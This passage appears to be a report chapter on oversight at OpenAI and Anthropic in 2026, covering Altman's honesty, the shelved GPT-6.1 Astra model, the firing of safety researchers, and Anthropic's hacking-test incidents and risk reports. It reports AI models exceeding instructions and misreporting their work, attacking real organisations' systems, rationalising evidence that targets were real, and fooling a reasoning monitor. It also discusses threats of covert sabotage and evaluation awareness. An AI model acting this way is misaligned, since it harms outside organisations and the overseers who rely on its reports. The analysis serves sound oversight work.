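More evidence came out in spring 2026, when OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk took the company and Altman to court, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. Toner testified that the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, not on any single event, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, said he had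 been thinking about his concerns for about a year beforehand.

The most specific testimony came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she said no when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) adds that she checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's.

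That is good evidence that the two accounts differed, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he may have misunderstood the lawyers. In testimony reported in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings". According to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, Murati said her complaints were about his management, but she had supported his return because she feared the company would fall apart.

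The jury found for OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Musk had sued over the charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the directors.

Murati's check required one conversation and no technical knowledge. But she worked at OpenAI, knew the model was supposed to go through a review, and knew whom to ask. A director who had never heard of the model would not have known to check.

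### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised that over the next four years the team would get 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. Researchers deciding whether to join had reason to care about this assurance of capacity, because they could not run large experiments without the computing power.

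The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Altman agreed with him that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to getting 20 per cent.

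OpenAI has not published figures for what the team used, so estimates of the shortfall depend on unnamed sources. Their account is consistent with that of Leike, who had led the team. Even with the figures, it would be hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise, because the promise was vague.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and so owed the team 20 units by July 2027. If it had provided them at an even rate, the team would have received about 4 units in the ten months it existed. If OpenAI planned to provide most of the total in the fourth year, the team might have received only 1 unit and still been on schedule. According to Fortune, nobody told the team which schedule applied.

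The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date". If the company had 100 units when it made the promise and 400 later, the promised 20 would be 5 per cent of the later total. Someone who remembered the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would have expected 80.

The directors could have checked this assurance without understanding the research. They needed a definition of the 20 per cent, a schedule, and a monthly count of the hours each team used the company's chips, which they could have monitored like a budget. The best time to ask for the definition was before the announcement, when a vague promise was still easy to correct.

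### What part-time directors can check

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than ten days after the company dissolved the Superalignment team. The committee's first members were Altman and three other directors, and its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safeguards (Fortune, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to assess safeguards he was responsible for. He left the committee that September.

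The committee's chair is now Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, so it has technical expertise at the top. It also gained stronger powers in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure its business. The committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release. When directors of the business decide on safety matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

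Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance. He said its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. It also objects that the committee consists of part-time directors and that there is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. OpenAI may have provided staff without saying so, since its agreement to support the non-profit is not public. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both the non-profit's board and the company's, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grantmaking organisation.

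Directors don't need technical staff to ask for data and refuse to approve a model until they receive it. Nor do they need technical staff to ask two executives the same question separately, as Murati in effect did, or to ask whether a model went through every review that OpenAI's rules require. They can also compare a model's test results with the previous model's.

Directors would find it much harder to judge whether a test could have detected the problem, and they cannot ask about something nobody has mentioned. *Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier security failures before OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers in July 2026. OpenAI later acknowledged that its automatic monitors had not been running on the tests involved. A layperson could have understood this, as with the single sensor on the 737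 MAX, but a director would have had to ask about it or someone would have had to volunteer it. One remedy is a standing request to be told about every test that ran without monitoring and every review that was skipped.

### The model OpenAI held back

According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company had intended to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, to handle complex tasks with less human help.

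The new model was better at finishing such tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was also less reliable at telling users what it had done, and that it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

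The two problems may be connected. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", a tendency to stop before finishing a task. A model that pushes through obstacles will sometimes push through one that its user wanted left alone. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain on a trade-off between safety and other aims.

This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which has not named the two evaluations, so it is not strictly verification. A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, but OpenAI did stand to gain some credit for caution. Altman had backed calls for slower AI development earlier that month, and the company's annual developer conference was a day away.

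The result was harder to dismiss than Roger Boisjoly's objection to the Challenger launch, which he could not quantify. OpenAI could compare the new model's results with those of the model users already had. Anyone who wanted to release the new model would have had to argue that the evaluations were wrong or that users should accept worse behavior.

OpenAI also put the burden of proof in the right place by expecting the model to meet a standard before release. Jain's team did not need to show that a disaster was coming, as Thiokol's engineers had to. Doubts about a test result are also easier to settle than doubts about a person's warning, because other people can run the test again. A manager who dislikes a warning can question the motives of the person who gave it, or wait for that person to leave.

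OpenAI may have shelved the model for less flattering reasons. Customers do not want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so the evaluations had found a commercial defect as well as a safety problem. A small chance of catastrophe in a model that customers loved would have been a harder test of OpenAI's safety standards. The company was also under heavy public scrutiny after the July incident. One shelved model is not enough to show how much each reason mattered.

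Who sets the standard also matters. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that the decision was fairly close, and the same results might have led to a release if the standard had been slightly lower. A board could ask OpenAI to write down the standard before testing begins and to report any later changes to that standard.

### The resignation of David Robinson

Within about a week, David Robinson quit OpenAI after three and a half years there. He had led the writing of its safety reports, overseeing those for 12 major launches, and had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. His essay in The Atlantic was titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

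Robinson argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he objected in particular to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Some failures are bound to get through under that approach, and they become more serious as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to use safety experts from other industries and, before building much more capable models, to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

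Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was working more with outside evaluators. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports the first claim but does not answer Robinson's main point, because a company can hold back the models that fail its tests and still depend too much on finding problems after they occur.

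Some colleagues took Robinson's critique seriously. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called its core "substantial and correct", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Another OpenAI employee defended iterative deployment as a great success, partly because people had learned of the dangers through it.

No single test can settle a complaint about culture, which makes it easy for managers to dismiss, but parts of it can be checked. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. The board could find out in an afternoon how many such people OpenAI employed and what authority they had over a launch.

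### Three dismissals and an outside evaluator

In the same week it shelved the model, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, while METR investigated the July incident. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

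All three worried about losing a way to supervise AI. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for a leak.

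Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its inquiry. The investigators asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, a private messaging app, and found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking anything confidential.

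Each of them describes a different reason for the dismissal:

| Researcher | What OpenAI said, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way and used unapproved channels. | Talking to METR was his job. |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations. | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt about preserving readable reasoning, and removed company secrets first. |
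| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it. |

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he was told the reason for his firing only verbally and without details. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. OpenAI's research leaders denied this in a public note on 9 October. They said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They did not say what the breach was. A spokeswoman said OpenAI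 had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said Wang's access to the email was not in itself the problem.

The two accounts of the contact with METR partly agree. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and he agrees that he also used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. The accounts differ on whether he or his colleagues passed on secrets, and whether using the app was a serious offence. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its designs. Even Anthropic, a rival that agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, told its employees not to share model architectures with METR's staff.

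Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute on the public evidence. The company has produced no leaked document, and messages that have disappeared cannot show whether their senders leaked anything. But the Safety and Security Committee, to which the three addressed their letter, could ask to see the investigation file. Its members could then find out, without needing to understand the model's design, what information each person allegedly mishandled, who received it and which rule that broke.

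The answer is particularly important to the directors because staff are one of their few sources of information that does not pass through the chief executive. In an earlier dispute of this kind, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company formally warned him for sending the board a memo about security and later told him the memo was why he was losing his job, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said his concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

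Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. If so, a lack of complaints is weaker evidence that a launch is safe. Suppose one launch in ten has a serious fault that someone on the staff knows about, and that staff never raise false alarms. If they would report 80 per cent of such faults to the board, a launch with no complaints has about a 2 per cent chance of a hidden fault. If fear cuts reporting to 20 per cent, the chance is about 8 per cent. The directors would hear fewer warnings and might conclude that safety had improved.

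This could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, because the remaining staff do not know them. The three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, but as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it would have said so whether or not it meant it. Written rules would be better evidence, since employees could see whether the company followed them.

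## AI tests wrongly believed to be offline, 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disclosed that three of its models had entered real organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. Irregular, a partner company, had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet and neither company knew. There is no public record of anyone at either company doubting that the tests were offline, so unlike at OpenAI, there was no known warning for managers to ignore.

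### Why hacking tests need a sealed network

Before releasing a model, developers need to know how well it can hack so that they can choose suitable safeguards. The usual test is a "capture the flag" exercise, which human security specialists also use for training. Testers hide secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic ran its first such tests in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company also uses outside partners because they offer more varied scenarios and assess its models independently.

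Testers run Claude without the safeguards that block hacking in its public versions, because those safeguards would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the exercises also favour persistence. A model that finds one way blocked is supposed to look for another, and testers may run the same exercise thousands of times. The main protection for people outside the test is that the simulated network has no connection to the internet.

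Saying that a test is offline is a safety assurance. If it is false, the model may be able to reach computers other than the fictional company's, and a successful attack becomes a real break-in instead of a useful measurement.

### The review of July 2026

Anthropic looked for the problem only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a letter to Anthropic, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted that in late May a team at OpenAI had seen the models communicating without permission, but nobody had escalated it.

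Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

The search covered 141,006 test runs. The three incidents involved six of them, four of which affected the same organisation. In those four, the most serious, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The earliest incident known at the time dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

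Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which would rarely catch something that happened in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic does deserve some credit for looking, because the organisations had not complained and might never have found out if it had kept quiet.

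### Whose job was the check?

In its July account, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but did not say what each side had thought. Anthropic could have assumed that Irregular, which built the test environment, had sealed it. Irregular could have assumed that Anthropic, its customer, had decided how much internet access it wanted and would check that the setup matched, particularly as some hacking tests use the internet on purpose. Each company could then have taken the other's silence as confirmation.

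Either party could have found out that the tests were not offline. Anthropic listed several checks that might have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the runs live and reading the network logs more thoroughly.

The simplest check would have been to try contacting an outside website from inside the test, which takes seconds. This would probably have exposed the fault behind the four runs against the same company, where the model's machine had a direct internet connection. It might have missed the fault with Claude Mythos 5, which reached the internet by a less direct route.

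Twenty-two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Anthropic on 10 August whether it had verified its partner's environment and why Irregular had not detected the incidents. Casar, one of the 22, was not satisfied with the reply. He asked again whether anyone at either company had seen unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July, whether they had kept network logs, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

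The last of these questions is the most useful. The FAA at least had a record of which certification tasks it had handed to Boeing. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is a sensible way to get faults repaired, but outsiders cannot learn from it who was supposed to make the check, or whether anyone was.

### The transcripts the first search missed

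Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, but only those in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, even though a mistake about which tests could reach the internet had caused the incidents. It also relied on an AI agent for the search, partly to disclose its findings quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been online.

In August, while assembling records for METR, which it had asked to investigate, Anthropic came across material that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the incident on 9 September. Anthropic's search had already missed it when members of Congress asked on 10 August what basis the company had for assuring them that no comparable incident remained undiscovered.

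In the January test, the model made its task impossible by accidentally making its target unreachable. It tried eight times to quit, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software stopped it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports. The model eventually entered an outsider's system and read one person's private information. The run ended only when it reached its usage limit.

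Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, which covered seven runs in all, and no others of similar or worse severity.

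Finding the four incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that caught half of all such incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen, and its designers already knew what these four looked like. Anthropic's statement also did not rule out milder cases. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October the company disclosed some it had found in late September. In one, a Claude model posed as a possible witness and sent a police department a tip about a homicide.

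### Operational failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, which is an AI model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers did not intend. It had reasonable arguments for this, since it had told the models in its prompts that they were offline, realistic details are normal in such exercises, and the models had instructions to attack. None of them appeared to pursue any goal except capturing the flag. The newest of the three also stopped once it concluded that its target was real, which Anthropic gave as a reason for cautious optimism.

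The four models responded quite differently to the systems they reached:

| Model | Runs | How its written reasoning described the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | Tried to quit, then attacked |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company, but one it assumed it was allowed to attack | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated, after briefly considering that it might be real | Continued |
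| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated at first, real later | Stopped |

Anthropic's July judgement relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. The members of Congress objected that, according to Anthropic's own research, such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the models' stated beliefs in any other way.

Anthropic's reply to Congress in August still called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That claim was narrower than it may have seemed, because a model can share its testers' goal of capturing the flag and still use means they would never have allowed.

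On 31 August, a week after the reply, Anthropic said the incidents reflected two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. On 9 September it withdrew the July claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It now described the models' reasoning as biased towards whatever let them continue, and their conduct as reckless.

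The best evidence for the change concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as real. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly recognised the output as real after about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair because only the copies were asked directly, but for 72 per cent of its actions the original labelled the output simulated without being asked.

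Anthropic also reran parts of the transcript with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still took steps outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns, much the same as before. The model abandoned its original plan in every rerun only when it was told outright that the target was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

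These reruns are artificial because they start partway through a run in which the model was already misbehaving. Still, they make it hard to argue that Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it had been misled about the internet. They also give less reason for optimism about the research model, whose decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued its attack in most of its reruns.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had meanwhile seen similar behaviour in a hacking test for which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. This was its standard practice then but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The open connection in Irregular's tests therefore explains how the models reached real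 systems, but not why most of them continued.

Whether this counts as misalignment affects the remedy. Sealing the network would be enough if the fault was purely operational, but if the models also tend to explain away evidence of harm, they may do so in places nobody can seal. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to hack anything. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

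Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems, which checks a model's written reasoning after a run for signs of recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The system was relying on an unverified assurance from the model, just as Anthropic had relied on one about the network. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch this kind of behaviour reliably.

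### New rules for test partners

In its post of 31 August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had made a broad effort to improve its security that spring but had overlooked tests, especially those in partners' environments. The company now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules.

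Hacking tests must run without internet access by default, and the configuration must pass a check before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge is solvable, because models given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. During the test, a monitor that knows the permitted targets should alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond them.

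Anthropic also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if someone has left a connection open, which would make the second false. Instructions don't always work, though. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 in reruns which targets were permitted, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more steps since.

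Checking before every evaluation is clearly better than assuming that someone has checked. But the rules apply to the partners, and they don't specify whether Anthropic repeats the check or sees its results. If Anthropic only receives a partner's assurance that the network is sealed, it will again be relying on a claim it hasn't verified, although the partner will at least know that it is responsible for checking.

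METR's investigation could establish who was meant to check the network before July. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. By early December 2026, METR had not published findings on the four incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research is separate from this investigation.

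## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published long reports that give extensive arguments and evidence for its claim that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The non-profit METR has reviewed several of these reports. Anthropic gave no argument or evidence when it told the same models that their hacking tests were offline.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

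The reports resemble safety cases, which engineers write for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the claim might be that a lorry's brakes will hold on a mountain road with a full load. The argument might be that the pads are thick enough and that a second hydraulic circuit will work if the first one leaks, supported by a measurement of the pads and a test of each circuit. Someone who knows that both circuits share a pipe can then point to the step that is wrong.

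A safety case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a hot-air duct.

The Nimrod had a safety case that should have caught this hazard. But the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the document as paperwork to confirm that. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved but gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing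 them would look for danger instead of assuming safety.

Anthropic faces a similar temptation, because people are often already using a model by the time it publishes the argument for the model's safety. For example, Anthropic said it would publish its report on Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after launching the model.

### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The part on misalignment covers only outcomes in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as the model sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code or copying itself to outside computers.

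Anthropic divides misalignment into what it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent

Most of the argument's eight claims say that one of these factors is small:

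| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. | Limited capability |
| 2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm. | Observed behaviour |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. | Alignment tests and experience with earlier models |
| 4. Unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts will probably do little harm. | The same, plus limited capability |
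| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. | Safeguards |
| 6. It would be somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment. | Safeguards |
| 7. The eight pathways cover the important dangers. | Judgement |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone built in deliberately is low. | The difficulty of doing it, and a lack of motive |

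The first claim matters most. In tests, the models were bad at complex reasoning without writing it down, and at disguising what they were doing. Several later claims rely on Anthropic having seen no serious plots, which is evidence that there are none only if a model could not hide one. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if the first were false, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model that was good at acting covertly might also hide that ability, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be better at it than it believes.

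Because several claims depend on the first, multiplying the factors can make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of being misaligned, misalignment has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to catastrophe if nothing stops it, and the safeguards have a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The product is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model can act covertly after all, which would raise each factor to 1 in 2. The overall risk rises to about 1 in 75 (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.125), nearly all of it from the possibility that the first claim is wrong.

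Anthropic gives four reasons for the third claim. It had not seen severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic also thinks it unlikely that its training produced misbehaviour that never appeared during training, and its alignment tests found nothing severe. The tests are weaker evidence if models can tell when they are being tested ("evaluation awareness"), which Anthropic says may be more common than it believes. The company also had Claude review the argument. A model's review of the case for its own safety is odd evidence, but this one did include the criticism that a developer who knows what its tests measure may end up training models to do well on them.

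On safeguards, Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that the company would probably notice at least one attempt and respond. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, 20 attempts would give an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one. But if all the attempts exploit the same blind spot, repetition doesn't make discovery more likely. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had not noticed its models breaking into real systems until it went looking in July. Those break-ins happened during tests, whereas Anthropic's claim is mainly about everyday internal use of its models. Still, Anthropic had missed four separate runs that hit the same company.

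### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had judged the risk from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic thought its claims about the eight pathways still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of those claims. Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating but pointed out that Anthropic's eighth claim already put one part of the risk at "low", so the total risk had to be at least "low".

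The higher rating counts against a Nimrod-style reading of the report, since writers who had assumed safety would have had little reason to choose it. Anthropic also disclosed embarrassing facts about its practices. Its grading of models during training had sometimes included their written reasoning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. It had also run unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources and no monitoring.

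But Anthropic published the report before it had reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, and within a month it withdrew its view that the July incidents were mainly operational failures. This especially weakens the second claim, because Anthropic's confidence that known misalignment would do little harm depended partly on how it interpreted the models' motives.

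### METR's first review

In the first of these reports, a practice run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that the models were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They also argued that the models were unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes, and could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks.

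METR had good access. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected to rely on in its judgement, though it could not publish the answers. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

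Anthropic removed text from the public version that might help people misuse its models or that revealed commercial secrets, and asked METR to comment on the cuts. METR thought they were small and reasonable.

METR agreed with the conclusion and thought the evidence was strong enough overall to support it. An earlier version of its review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised the report in response. METR's main remaining objection was that a model might act on bad aims "instinctively", without spelling them out in its written reasoning, so people reading the reasoning would see nothing wrong. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited capabilities.

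### The reviews of early 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text and other private material. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misalignment was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

METR's main doubt was about the alignment tests. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence in March, but it did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

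METR's next review, in May, was harsher. It covered a section of a separate document, Anthropic's February *Risk Report*. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic again shared private material, and METR could also use some of what it had seen for an earlier review.

Anthropic's evidence included a survey about the use of the model. METR thought the results showed little about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which was presumably the reassuring answer, since the company was arguing that the model could not do the work. One answer would not decide the matter, but it counts for more in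 a small survey, and readers of the summary could not have spotted the mistake.

METR also identified a gap in the argument. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could become dangerous earlier by making human researchers much faster.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it could have used only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. Even then, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

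### The October 2026 review

METR had much less access when it reviewed the August argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They had started before Anthropic announced that it had agreed to give some outside evaluators much more access.

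Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none altered their conclusions. Even an unused veto can lead a reviewer to soften criticism in advance, though there is little sign of that here.

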